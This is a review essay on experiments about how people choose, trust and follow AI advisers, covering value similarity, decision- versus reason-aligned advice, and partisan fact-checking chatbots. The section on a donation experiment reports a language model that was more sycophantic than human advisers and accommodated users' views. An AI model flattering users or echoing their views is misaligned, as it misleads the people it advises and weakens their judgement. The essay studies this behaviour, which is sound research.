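There are at least two ways people could respond to a match in values without having to notice it. One is a history of agreement. In the invented example, the similar AI agrees with the person 85 times out of 100. Pescetelli and Yeung's experiments with dots suggest that agreement alone can build trust, and someone could come to think the AI has good judgement without wondering about its values.

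The other is the close-call problem, since a similar AI disagrees only about questions on which the person is nearly undecided. Another invented example shows how much this can distort switch rates. Suppose a kidney can go to a younger patient or to one who has waited longer. The younger patient has a 4-point advantage on age, and the other patient has an advantage on waiting time that varies from case to case. Call it *y*. A participant who gives age 60% of the weight and waiting time 40% prefers the younger patient by

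0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × *y* = 2.4 − 0.4*y*

points, and so chooses the younger patient whenever *y* is below 6. A similar AI weights the two equally and recommends the younger patient only when *y* is below 4. The two therefore disagree only when *y* is between 4 and 6, where the participant's preference is never stronger than 0.8 points. A dissimilar AI gives age 10% of the weight and waiting time 90%. It disagrees with the participant whenever *y* is between about 0.4 and 6, and in some of those cases the participant's preference is as strong as 2.2 points.

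Suppose the participant switches to the answer of any adviser who disagrees with them whenever their own preference is weaker than 0.8 points, and never otherwise. They would switch to the similar AI's answer every time it disagreed. If all values of *y* were equally likely, they would switch to the dissimilar AI's answer in only about 36% of disagreements. A researcher who saw those rates could easily conclude that the participant trusts the similar AI more, even though the participant applies the same rule to both.

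To rule this out, an experimenter could compare only disagreements in which people felt equally strongly at the start. Giving both AIs the same recommendations would be awkward because each AI displayed its values through its recommendations.

### Machines that make human mistakes

The same pattern appears in an experiment unrelated to values. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, varied whether a machine made the same mistakes as people. They first had 305 people judge whether a face belonged to someone over 21, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to see the other person again. Their answers showed which questions people found hard. Another 596 people then answered the same questions with a machine's help.

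The human-like machine made mistakes only on the questions that people most often got wrong, the opposite machine only on those that people most often got right, and a third machine at random. The researchers kept the three equally accurate. Each participant answered each of 50 questions once before and once after seeing the machine's answer. They learned the correct answer to each of the first 25, so they could become familiar with the machine. On the last 25, they gained 10 cents for every correct answer and lost 10 cents for every wrong one.

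The table gives the results per 100 decisions.

| Machine's mistakes | Initial disagreements | Switches to its answer | Switch rate | Switches away after agreeing | Net change towards its answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 25.6 | 11.1 | 43% | 1.2 | 9.9 |
| Random | 44.3 | 13.7 | 31% | 0.9 | 12.8 |
| Opposite of human | 56.8 | 15.0 | 26% | 0.6 | 14.4 |

As in the kidney experiment, people were more likely to change their answer when the similar AI disagreed with them than when the dissimilar one did, but the dissimilar AI had more influence overall. The fifth column shows that people rarely changed an answer after the AI had agreed with it, so the simple formula leaves out very little.

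Judging whether a face is over 21 doesn't involve values. If this pattern arises even there, the kidney result might also depend largely on how often the AI gave the same answers as the participant, and little on the AI's ethics.

Participants also rated the human-like machine as more useful, more predictable and about 6 percentage points more accurate than the opposite one, although the two were equally accurate. Marks and colleagues' participants similarly overrated sources with politics like their own. The opposite machine raised people's accuracy slightly more, because it was right on the questions where they most needed help, but the difference was only borderline significant.

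The human-like machine was also more persuasive when it was wrong. According to the researchers' regression, people switched to its answer in about 47% of disagreements when it was right and 34% when it was wrong, compared with about 36% and 12% for the opposite machine. Because of the close-call problem, the experiment can't show whether people stopped checking a machine that resembled them or whether its mistakes were just harder to spot. The opposite machine made its mistakes on questions that nearly everyone found easy, where bad advice is easiest to notice, while the human-like machine made its mistakes on questions that already confused most people.

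### Choosing between two AIs

Li and Xu tested perceived similarity more directly and compared AI advisers with human ones. Their work therefore tests the media equation, which predicts no difference between the two, against the unique-agent hypothesis.

In their first experiment, 145 people aged 18 to 27 read statements on social issues by two advisers, one with conservative values and one with open values. Half of the participants believed both advisers were AIs, and the other half believed both were people. Each participant said which adviser's views were closer to their own. They then considered dilemmas in finance, healthcare and human resources, rated how willing they would be to ask each adviser, and chose whose advice they would rather adopt. They rated their certainty in that choice from 1 to 4. The adoption score was this rating, made negative if they had chosen the less similar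 adviser.

Participants clearly preferred the like-minded adviser. The effect size for adopting an AI's advice was *d* = 0.85, meaning the average score was 0.85 standard deviations above zero. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 80% of people would favour the like-minded AI. For human advisers, *d* was 0.92, a difference that chance could easily have produced. For asking for advice, *d* was 0.79 with both AI and human advisers.

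In the second experiment, Li and Xu gave 116 people the Schwartz questionnaire and then showed them charts comparing their values with those of two advisers, one a close match and the other a poor one. Some scenarios now called for a judgement of fact and others for a judgement of value. Participants again preferred the closely matched adviser, and more strongly than before (*d* = 1.63 for adopting an AI's advice and 1.60 for a person's).

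On questions of value, participants cared less about whether advisers shared their values when the advisers were AIs than when they were people. On factual questions, there was no clear difference. The results therefore fit the media equation better on factual questions and the unique-agent hypothesis better on questions of value. The evidence that the two kinds of question differ in this way is reasonably strong for adopting advice (*p* = 0.006) and borderline for asking for it (*p* = 0.053).

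Li and Xu think that a question about values reminds people that an AI has no real values of its own, so a match with it means less. On a factual question, they suggest, people don't think about this and instead treat the AI like a person. That is plausible, but they didn't measure what participants were thinking. The effect of matching values on factual questions is also odd, although Twyman and colleagues found it too when students estimated the risks of scuba diving and heroin.

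Li and Xu also warn that people may be less vigilant about an AI's values than about a person's on the questions where values matter most. Their scores can't establish this because they record only the gap between the two advisers. Suppose someone rates their willingness to ask a like-minded person for advice at 8 and a person with different values at 4. If the gap shrinks to 2 for the AIs, the ratings might be 8 and 6, which would mean the rater is too relaxed about the AI with different values. But they might also be 4 and 2, which would mean the rater doesn't much want moral advice from any machine, and that wouldn't be a reason to worry about vigilance.

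Li and Xu excluded participants who contradicted themselves about which adviser was more similar to them, and in the second experiment they also excluded those who named the wrong adviser. Excluding people who don't notice the similarity can inflate an effect, because it leaves only those on whom the manipulation worked. That hardly matters here, since they excluded only 2 of 147 people in the first experiment and 4 of 120 in the second.

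A greater concern is that almost all participants in the second experiment noticed the match, which they were shown in a chart of the AI's values next to their own. Chatbots don't come with such a chart, and Mehrotra and colleagues' participants often failed to recognize the agent whose values were supposed to be closest to theirs. The large effects in the second experiment therefore suggest what people would prefer if they knew an AI's values, but may greatly overstate how much values affect their choices when they have to guess.

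The setting probably inflated the effects as well. Participants chose between two advisers and knew little about them except their values, so values were almost bound to matter. In real life they would also know which chatbot was cheaper, which one a friend had recommended and which had given them a useless answer last week. The scenarios were also imaginary, as Li and Xu acknowledge. Participants didn't have to live with the outcome of their choice, unlike a parent who really faces the promotion dilemma. They were all under 30 and about two-thirds were women, so it isn't clear how far the results apply to anyone else. Their answers in the first experiment were also not very consistent across the three dilemmas, although the overall pattern was the same in each.

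### Liking an adviser and acting on its advice

In studies of stated willingness, there is decent evidence that people favour an AI when they believe it shares their values. Li and Xu found this twice, showing participants the match in a different way each time, and the correlation reported by Mehrotra and colleagues is consistent with it. More recent work with language models has often measured stated willingness too. Park and colleagues, for instance, used replies written by a language model to separate shared conclusions from shared reasons, but they measured which adviser participants said they would choose.

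The evidence on behaviour is much weaker. Narayanan and colleagues observed people changing their decisions, but those decisions did not affect who received a kidney, and close calls could explain the higher switch rate. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues paid people for correct answers, but the questions were factual. None of these experiments shows that believing an AI shares your values makes you more likely to change a decision with real consequences.

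Willingness to follow advice may also be a poor guide to behaviour. In an experiment described in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how much real money to donate after discussing it with a language model, with another person, or with nobody. The language model was more sycophantic than the human advisers, according to both the participants and the researchers' analysis of the chats. It also became more like the people it advised by accommodating their views. People preferred its advice, but the amounts donated did not differ between the three groups.

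When advisers suggested an amount to give, the language model suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90, so there was little reason to expect the two kinds of advice to have different effects. The comparison between AI and human advice is also less clear because only 64% of the people who talked to a human believed that they had. Neither point explains why people who received advice gave no more or less than people who received none.

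The formula from the kidney experiment offers one possible explanation. An AI that adapts to its users' views will seldom disagree with them, so it has few chances to change their decisions. Users could therefore see a chatbot's values as very similar to their own even though it has almost no influence on what they do. This is only a guess about the donation experiment, which was not designed to test whether shared values make advice more persuasive.

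Moral advice from an AI can influence people's choices. In a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff gave participants advice on nine dilemmas about sacrificing someone to save others. Deontological advice made people more likely to choose the deontological option, while utilitarian advice had little effect. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made no noticeable difference. A second study found the same in everyday dilemmas. Shared values might explain why deontological advice had more effect, if most participants leaned towards the deontological answer from the start. An equally plausible explanation is that people are easier to talk out of a sacrifice than into one.

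Value similarity is harder to test with a real chatbot than with the older machines, because the match can change during the conversation. The donation experiment found that the views a language model expresses when researchers question it on its own may not carry over to the advice it gives a person. If a researcher matches a chatbot to participants by giving it a questionnaire beforehand, the chatbot may still adapt to every participant during the chat, including those it was supposed to differ from.

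The user's answers can also shift. In experiments with three commercial language models, *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that after brief conversations, people temporarily reported giving more priority to openness to change and self-enhancement, and less to conservation and self-transcendence. The shift had receded by the next task, but it would be enough to distort a study that gave people the questionnaire straight after the chat. The parent who normally puts benevolence well above achievement might report a smaller gap after discussing the promotion with a chatbot. If the chatbot had argued for taking the job, the parent's values would then look closer to the chatbot's than they were when the conversation began.

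## Do people want an AI that shares their conclusions or their reasons?

An adviser who shares someone's values will usually recommend what that person already wants to do, so most experiments can't show whether people like the shared values or the shared conclusion. A chatbot can also reach the same conclusion for a different reason, as when it tells the family-minded parent to turn down the promotion for the sake of their career. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (2023) makes a similar distinction between reaching different conclusions and representing a problem differently. It suggests that people may be quicker to discount an adviser who makes a mistake if they know that the adviser sees the problem differently.

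Park and colleagues designed their November 2026 experiment to separate decision alignment from reason alignment.

### Three advisers and a birthday party

The 121 participants, from the US and the UK, filled in the values questionnaire and then read eight dilemmas written as messages to a chatbot. Four dilemmas set universalism or benevolence against achievement, and four set self-direction against conformity or security. In each dilemma, the option that matched a participant's higher-scoring value counted as the one their values favoured.

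In one dilemma, the writer's best friend Maya has spent months planning her 30th birthday party and is anxious about it. The writer is burned out and behind on a major presentation for Monday, and must decide whether to go or stay home and prepare. A language model wrote four replies, arguing for each option once from benevolence and once from achievement. A participant who ranked benevolence above achievement saw three of them, summarized here.

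| Adviser | Recommendation | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Fully aligned | Go to the party | Maya has always supported you, and close friends turn up when it matters |
| Decision-aligned | Go to the party | Turning up shows you can perform under pressure, which builds your reputation |
| Reason-aligned | Stay home | You would be too drained to be good company, and can give Maya real attention later |

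The researchers left out the fourth reply, which recommended staying home because the presentation was a test of competence. For someone who ranked achievement first, that reply would have been fully aligned, and advice to go to the party for the sake of their reputation would have been reason-aligned.

Each adviser had a colour and kept the same role throughout. After every dilemma, participants said which adviser they would want to ask if they faced a similar decision.

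These dilemmas are not typical. Park and colleagues started with 200 everyday dilemmas and needed ones where values from opposite sides of Schwartz's circle conflicted, so that each value would clearly favour a different option. One of the two language models that sorted the dilemmas classified only 57 as having such a conflict. Most of the others involved neighbouring values, such as care for one person against a family's security.

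### Why the 40% may not mean much

Participants chose the reason-aligned adviser 40% of the time, the fully aligned one 31% and the decision-aligned one 29%. The reason-aligned adviser led the fully aligned one by 8.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 13.7). Taken at face value, this result means that people prefer an adviser who argues from their values but recommends the opposite of what those values favour. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want alternatives based on things they care about, but acknowledge that their data can't establish this.

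Participants may instead have ignored the reasons completely, decided for themselves what to do, and picked an adviser who agreed. Two of the three advisers always recommended the value-favoured option, and only one recommended the other. If participants' own choices matched the one inferred from the questionnaire 60% of the time, those choices would split between two advisers, giving each about 30%, and the remaining 40% would all go to the reason-aligned adviser. This is almost exactly the observed result. If this explanation is right, the reason-aligned adviser, who was meant to disagree with participants, came first because it was the only one who agreed with a large minority of them.

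The experiment can't rule this out because the researchers never asked participants what they would do. A mismatch of 40% is also plausible. In another dilemma, Sarah wants her friend, a pianist, to play for free at her fundraiser, although she pays other performers. Someone can care far more about friends than about success and still think that Sarah should pay the pianist.

The sample makes this problem worse. Of the 121 participants, 88% ranked universalism and benevolence above achievement and power. The reason-aligned adviser therefore gave most people the same advice in the four dilemmas about those values: stay home for Maya's sake, charge Sarah for the good of the friendship, take a better-paid job at an ethically questionable company to improve it from within, and write a career-making feature on a band whose singer faces serious allegations, so that readers get a careful account.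 The preference for the reason-aligned adviser was stronger in these dilemmas than in the other four, so part of the headline result may just reflect how much participants liked these four paragraphs of advice.

Those paragraphs are also attractive because they let someone take the money or the evening off with a clear conscience. A person who already wanted the better-paid job would probably be delighted to hear that accepting it was public-spirited.

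### Looking for another point of view

People have good reasons to consult someone who sees things differently. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reviews evidence that independent advisers' errors tend to cancel out, and that advisers with different information can correct a person's biases.

People can also sometimes recognize when a difference is useful. In *Seeing Things Differently*, Kumar, Tham and Steyvers (2025) asked participants to estimate the number of objects in a jar, then showed them an adviser's estimate and viewing angle. Participants gave the estimate more weight when the adviser had the better view, whether they believed the adviser was a person or an AI. In one of Pescetelli and Yeung's dot experiments, participants who learned the right answers were influenced less by an adviser who shared their bias than by an unbiased adviser or one with the opposite bias, although the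 evidence was borderline.

In both cases, participants had some sign of who was better placed to answer. The pianist gets no such sign about whether charging Sarah is right, so these experiments don't show that people want different perspectives on contested questions.

The explanations from Park and colleagues' participants offer little support for the idea that people want to be challenged. Language models sorted 95 written explanations of which adviser people preferred overall. The most common reason, given by 31 people, was that the adviser matched their thinking, values or choices. Ten of those 31 preferred the reason-aligned adviser. They may have meant that it shared their values, or that they would have stayed home too.

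Another 18 people praised their adviser as balanced or fair, which is the closest of the five most common reasons to wanting another view. But 11 of the 18 preferred the decision-aligned adviser, and only 5 preferred the reason-aligned one. Every reply was designed to be one-sided, but an adviser that used career arguments to support a caring choice may have seemed to consider both sides.

Surprise, a third possible explanation, can't account for the pattern alone, unless people like surprising arguments only when they are also warm. The decision-aligned adviser's argument for going to a birthday party, to look competent, is at least as surprising as staying away out of friendship, but participants chose that adviser least often.

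An experimenter could separate these explanations by asking participants what they would do and then showing them advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes a way to do this with personal finance problems that each have two equally good solutions. If a participant picks one of them, the AI can confirm it or recommend the other without giving worse advice. Contested dilemmas have no agreed best answers, but an experimenter could still choose advice that matches or contradicts each person's stated choice.

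Adding the missing fourth reply would then give each option two advisers, which would remove the split vote. People who want agreement would choose advisers who support their stated plan, while people who want alternatives would choose advisers who oppose it, even when they feel sure of the plan. People who enjoy surprise would favour the unexpected arguments on both sides. Park and colleagues didn't ask for a decision after the advice, and doing so would show whether the alternative made anyone reconsider.

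### Do reasons matter once people like the answer?

The comparison between the fully aligned and decision-aligned advisers best tests whether reasons matter, because the two always recommended the same thing. The fully aligned adviser led by 1.9 points (confidence interval −3.7 to 7.2). This gives no evidence that people care about an adviser's reasons when they share its conclusion, although it doesn't rule out a modest preference.

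Participants may not have noticed the difference in reasons. The annotators who checked the replies for Park and colleagues could usually identify the value behind a single reply. But when they compared two replies that recommended the same option, they rated the difference in reasons an average of only 3.02 on a scale from 1 (the same reason) to 5 (clearly different reasons).

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers offers another explanation. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed people an AI's moral verdicts on everyday scenes and planted errors in some of the reasoning. Participants mostly agreed with verdicts that matched the majority view in the researchers' dataset. They spotted contradictions in the reasoning for those verdicts 55% of the time, compared with 82% for verdicts that went against the majority. The researchers associate agreement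 with less scrutiny.

The figures for flawless reasoning complicate that conclusion. Participants also reported errors in 27% of the flawless arguments for unpopular verdicts, but in only 4% of those for popular ones. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 55 points for contradictions under unpopular verdicts and 51 under popular ones, and 21 and 27 points for skipped steps. People were therefore about equally good at telling bad reasoning from good in both cases. The main difference was that they reported errors more readily when the verdict was unpopular. That could still explain why the decision-aligned adviser did almost as well as the fully aligned one, since participants who liked its recommendation may have been less inclined to find fault with its argument.

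In other settings, an AI's reasons can influence whether people agree with it. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, kept an AI's predictions the same and changed only the criteria its explanations emphasized. In two of three tasks, participants agreed with the AI more when those criteria matched their own.

### Consulting, drafting and acting

In the last part of the experiment, Park and colleagues asked participants which of the same advisers, if any, they would consult for each of six new tasks, and which, if any, they would let act for them. The tasks included apologizing to a friend, dividing $1,000 among charities and choosing which job candidates to move forward. Participants also read five messages from friends seeking advice, and chose whether to reply themselves or let an adviser draft a reply they could edit.

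The middle column below shows the fully aligned adviser's lead over the reason-aligned one, among people who chose an adviser.

| Role | Lead of fully aligned adviser (points) | Chose no adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about the eight dilemmas | −8.3 | Not an option |
| Consulting on a new task | +6.7 | 12% |
| Drafting a reply | +8.9 | 27% |
| Acting for the participant | +1.6 | 38% |

Across the three new tasks, the preference shifted by 12.9 points towards the fully aligned adviser. The researchers suggest that people may pay more attention to an adviser's decisions when it will be deciding for them. But the fully aligned adviser had already taken the lead for consulting, which leaves people with as much control as asking does, and its lead was smallest for acting, where the adviser's decision matters most. The reason-aligned adviser clearly lost its advantage on the new tasks, but none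 of the fully aligned adviser's three leads was statistically reliable.

The change in what participants could see is a more likely cause. In the eight dilemmas, they compared actual replies. In the new tasks, they had to guess what each adviser would say, with an optional reminder of its earlier decisions. The reminder may have drawn attention to decisions and away from reasons. Without a recommendation to read, participants also couldn't pick an adviser for agreeing with them about the current case. If split votes produced the reason-aligned adviser's original lead, that lead should have disappeared in the new tasks.

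The rise in refusals is more convincing because consulting and acting involved the same six tasks. Participants were 26 points more likely to refuse when the adviser would act, though seeing both questions on one screen may have encouraged them to answer them differently. The drafting figure is harder to compare because the situations were different and the alternative was to write the reply oneself.

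*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found a similar reluctance among 302 people, who preferred AI more for checking compliance with moral rules than for making moral decisions. Of those asked about moral decisions, 52% mentioned that moral situations are unique, compared with 33% of those asked about compliance.

Park and colleagues also found that people with stronger value priorities refused more often. The third of participants with the largest gaps between competing values refused in 17% of choices about consulting and 41% of choices about drafting, compared with 5% and 16% for the third with the smallest gaps. The researchers found no reliable link for acting. The analysis was exploratory, but it counts against the expectation that a close match in values will win people over. The people most inclined to do without an adviser were those for whom the researchers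 could be most confident about which option their values favoured.

### Do people only want to be agreed with?

The 40% figure would be much stronger evidence against this idea if the researchers had known what participants wanted to do. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) did ask first. They recorded the opinions of 1,000 people in the UK on a topic such as quotas for women in leadership or the use of animals in research. Each person then discussed the topic for three to five minutes with an AI randomly assigned to argue for or against it.

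People rated an AI that shared their opinion as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. The correlations for trust, competence and persuasiveness were only about 0.2 to 0.3, so agreement was far from the only thing that mattered. Because the experiment didn't vary opinions and reasons separately, it can't show how people would have rated an AI that argued against their view by appealing to their values.

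Despite these ratings, participants changed their opinions more after talking to an AI that disagreed with them. Some of this may be a statistical artefact. People who give a strong answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, which looks like persuasion if the AI disagreed and like resistance if it agreed. Eder and colleagues had no group that answered twice without talking to an AI, so they can't tell how much of the change would have happened anyway. The result still resembles that of the kidney experiment, in which the AI with different values changed more decisions overall.

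Together, the two experiments suggest that people tend to rate an AI more highly when it agrees with them, but that agreement doesn't make them willing to hand decisions over to it.

This creates a problem for designers, since the AI that users like best may add little to what they already think. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) analyses the trade-off between an AI that agrees with its users and one that makes up for their weaknesses, and proposes a system that switches between the two. Reason alignment might ease the trade-off, because an adviser can tell someone to skip the party while agreeing that Maya comes first. This would be worth testing on people who have already said they are going.

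## Does a chatbot's politics change how far people believe it?

Eder and colleagues' participants gave higher ratings to an AI that shared their opinion, but changed their opinions more after talking to one that didn't. A chatbot's politics can therefore have different effects on whether people choose it, how much they trust it and how far it changes their beliefs. The effect on choice is large. The effect on beliefs is smaller, and seems to come mainly from people giving less weight to a chatbot they think is on the other side, rather than more weight to one on their own.

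### Choosing a chatbot

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking chatbots from the same language model. One could search only left-leaning news outlets and had instructions to reflect left-leaning principles, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. The researchers showed participants some of the outlets each bot used, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, but didn't tell them which way either bot leaned.

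In the second of two experiments, 293 Americans picked one of these bots to check eight political headlines. The left bot was the choice of 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives picked the right bot. Liberals chose the bot that shared their politics more often than conservatives did, but their choices were closer to those of moderates. They picked the left bot only 13 points more often than moderates, while conservatives picked it 40 points less often. Some people in all three groups may have thought The Guardian a better source than Breitbart, and nobody could choose a neutral bot.

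On the social network X, users can ask a chatbot to fact-check a post by tagging the bot in a reply. The bots include Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, and one run by the AI search company Perplexity. Renault, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected about 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks from February to September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity.

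Because both bots answer on the same platform, the politics of X's users can't fully explain the difference. But people don't always tag a bot to get advice. The answer appears publicly under the post, so a user may tag Grok to embarrass whoever wrote it. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, used a language model to classify 47,899 requests to Grok from early 2026, and about a quarter were classified as rhetorical or not questions at all. Some of Grok's Republican users may have chosen it for support in an argument rather than because they would believe its answers themselves.

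The choice of chatbot can still affect the answers people get. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed only 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called the post true and the other false. A chatbot's reputation is also an imperfect guide to its answers. Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" AI. In a test of major chatbots reported by The Decoder, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but its one-sided answers still leaned left more often than right.

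People are less put off by a chatbot's politics than by a person's. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) asked 608 Democrats and Republicans to choose between talking about immigration for three minutes with someone from the other party and reflecting on their own death. The researchers adjusted the length of the reflection after each choice until the two options seemed equally unpleasant. Participants then had to do what they had chosen in the last round. On average, they were willing to think about death for 9.65 minutes to avoid talking to a human from the other party, but only 5.06 minutes to avoid an AI that represented it.

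### A warning that ChatGPT is on the other side

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told people that ChatGPT was biased and then had it argue with them, to test whether perceived politics affects what people believe. The 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1 with instructions to be persuasive but truthful, tried to talk each participant out of one such belief over three rounds of conversation.

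Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no message about bias. Another quarter read that no AI is perfectly neutral and that they should treat ChatGPT as a helpful tool, not a definitive source. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party, so Republicans read about left-leaning sources and Democrats about right-leaning ones. Half of this group got a stronger version that added facts about the politics of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi.

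Agreement with the mistaken belief, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no warning and by 0.86 among those who saw the strong one. The warning therefore cut the change by

(1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 = 28%

with a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 40%. The share of people who reversed their view completely fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. The lighter warning, without Altman, cut the change by 23% (9% to 35%). The general warning about AI bias made almost no difference, which suggests that people were reacting to the direction of the bias and not just to being told to be careful. It was also a more reassuring message, though, since it mentioned that AI companies work to reduce bias.

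The 28% cut may be an underestimate. As in Eder and colleagues' experiment, everyone talked to an AI, so some of the change may be people's usual drift towards milder answers. If this drift made up 0.20 points of the change in each group, ChatGPT's own effect would have been 1.00 without the warning and 0.66 with it. The gap between the groups would still be 0.34 points, but the cut would be 34%.

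No group read that ChatGPT leaned towards their own party. The experiment therefore shows how much less people believe a chatbot they think opposes their politics, but not whether they believe one more when they think it shares their politics. Most people in the unwarned group had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics, so the experiment roughly compared a chatbot seen as politically opposed with one seen as neutral.

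People also don't seem to have used the warning very precisely. A Republican who supports rent control and hears that ChatGPT leans left should, if anything, be impressed when it argues against rent control, since a left-leaning source would have little reason to take that side. Yet the warnings still had an effect when DiGiuseppe and Robison accounted for whether a mistaken belief fitted the participant's party. They also found no reliable difference between Republicans and Democrats, or between strong and weak partisans. These subgroup comparisons were less precise than the main result, but they don't suggest that only the most committed partisans discounted what ChatGPT told them.

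### Arguing back

People who distrust a source might stop listening, type a few words and wait for the conversation to end. To see whether this happened, DiGiuseppe and Robison counted participants' words and had a language model compare pairs of transcripts, judging which participant was more argumentative and, separately, which was more dismissive. Each transcript appeared in about 30 comparisons. The researchers then converted these judgements into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank chess players from the results of their games. If two transcripts have argumentativeness scores *a* and *b*, the model puts the chance that the judge picks the first at

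e<sup>*a*</sup> / (e<sup>*a*</sup> + e<sup>*b*</sup>)

so a one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance.

People who saw the strong warning wrote more and argued more than people who saw no warning, but showed little sign of being more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison interpret this as motivated reasoning, in which people look for reasons to defend what their side believes. But a careful person would also argue with a source they had just heard was biased. The transcripts can't separate the two explanations, because ChatGPT always argued for the economists' position. An experimenter would need to have ChatGPT defend some false claims as well. If warned people resisted the false claims more than the true ones, the warning would have improved their judgement, but if they resisted both equally, it would only have made them harder to persuade.

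After the strong warning, people rated ChatGPT's arguments 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive, and their willingness to use it again to challenge their opinions fell by 0.20 standard deviations. Their general trust in AI chatbots fell by only 0.10, so a researcher who asked only about general trust would have concluded that the warning had little effect.

### Fact-checkers with a leaning

The results from He and colleagues look very different. In their first experiment, 412 people rated how much they trusted eight political headlines on a five-point scale. They then checked four of the headlines with one bot and four with the other, and rated each again. People in the second experiment did the same with the bot they had chosen. Both bots began every answer by calling the headline true, false or unverifiable, then gave sources, with left-leaning outlets marked in blue and right-leaning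 ones in red.

The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headline | Bot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When a bot wrongly called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose when the bot correctly called it true. People were more resistant when a bot called a false headline true. The bots were right about 80% to 91% of the time, so the figures for wrong verdicts depend on relatively few cases. The headlines the bots misjudged may also have been the ones most likely to fool people.

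Politics made little difference to these changes. For false headlines, it didn't matter how far a participant thought the bot's politics were from their own. For true headlines in the first experiment, it depended on the news. He and colleagues placed participants, bots and headlines on seven-point political scales, with the position of a headline reflecting which party the news would help. In their regression, each extra point of distance between participant and bot changed the gain in trust by

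0.099 − 0.051 × (distance between participant and headline)

The two terms roughly cancel when the headline is two points away. When it is four points away, each extra point of distance from the bot lowers trust by about 0.1 points, so moving the bot four points further away would lower it by about 0.4. That is a little under half of the roughly 0.9 points that a correct verdict typically added, but it applies only to true news that favours the other side.

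For those headlines, bots that people saw as politically moderate raised trust more than bots they saw as distant. Bots they saw as close to their own politics did not reliably differ from either. As with the warnings about ChatGPT, there is some evidence that a bot has less influence when it seems opposed to people's politics, but none that it has more when it seems like-minded.

One explanation is that people discount partisans who vouch for good news about their own side. If a liberal doubts a headline that flatters Republicans, confirmation from a bot that quotes Fox News may not be very persuasive. But a right-leaning bot should then be especially convincing when it goes against its own side by calling such a headline false, and He and colleagues found no such pattern.

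Cause and effect may run the other way, as in the Zurich survey on nuclear power and pesticides. Participants rated the bots' politics after using them, so someone who disliked a bot's verdict may have decided that it was on the other side. A comparison based on the politics the researchers gave each bot avoids this problem. In that comparison, trust in true headlines also rose more when the bot's politics matched the participant's, but He and colleagues classed the difference as negligible.

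The penalty could still affect many requests on X. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok told doubtful users that a post was true 51.4% of the times it gave a clear verdict. Confirming a true claim is the case in which He and colleagues found that a bot's politics can matter.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The 28% cut and the negligible difference are effects of about the same size, though the first sounds much larger. He and colleagues measured the difference with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a rating made with a matching bot shows a larger gain in trust than one made with an opposed bot, minus the chance that it shows a smaller gain. For true headlines, Cliff's delta was 0.11, which would be a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations if the gains followed bell curves with equal spread. DiGiuseppe and Robison's strong warning had an effect of 0.22 standard deviations.

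A difference remains, because the bots' politics didn't affect trust in false headlines. Facts may be less political than opinions. The six economic beliefs are mostly causal claims, but they are closely tied to views about what governments should do, and one is that the government should balance its budget as a household does. Participants also already held these beliefs, whereas many of them would have had no settled view about a recent headline, and so less to defend.

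If so, a chatbot's politics might matter even more on contested questions, where no expert consensus or fact-check can settle who is right. Neither study tested this, because the researchers treated one answer as correct throughout.

Even on factual questions, people's responses to a chatbot can depend on their politics. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues showed people fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate overall, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded to it differently. Naming Perplexity produced no such split.

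An explicit label may have more effect on belief than a leaning that people have to infer. In the study by He and colleagues, participants saw where each bot got its news, and most worked out its politics, but they were not told that its answers might be biased against people like them. DiGiuseppe and Robison gave their participants that warning. Grok's name may also work like a label, because the public associates it with Musk.

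Experience with the bots may also have softened any first impression. Participants in the study by He and colleagues could question each bot as much as they liked, follow its searches and read its sources, which often included independent fact-checkers such as Snopes. The participants who were warned about ChatGPT had three rounds of conversation with it, and its arguments were their only reason to revise what they had read about it.

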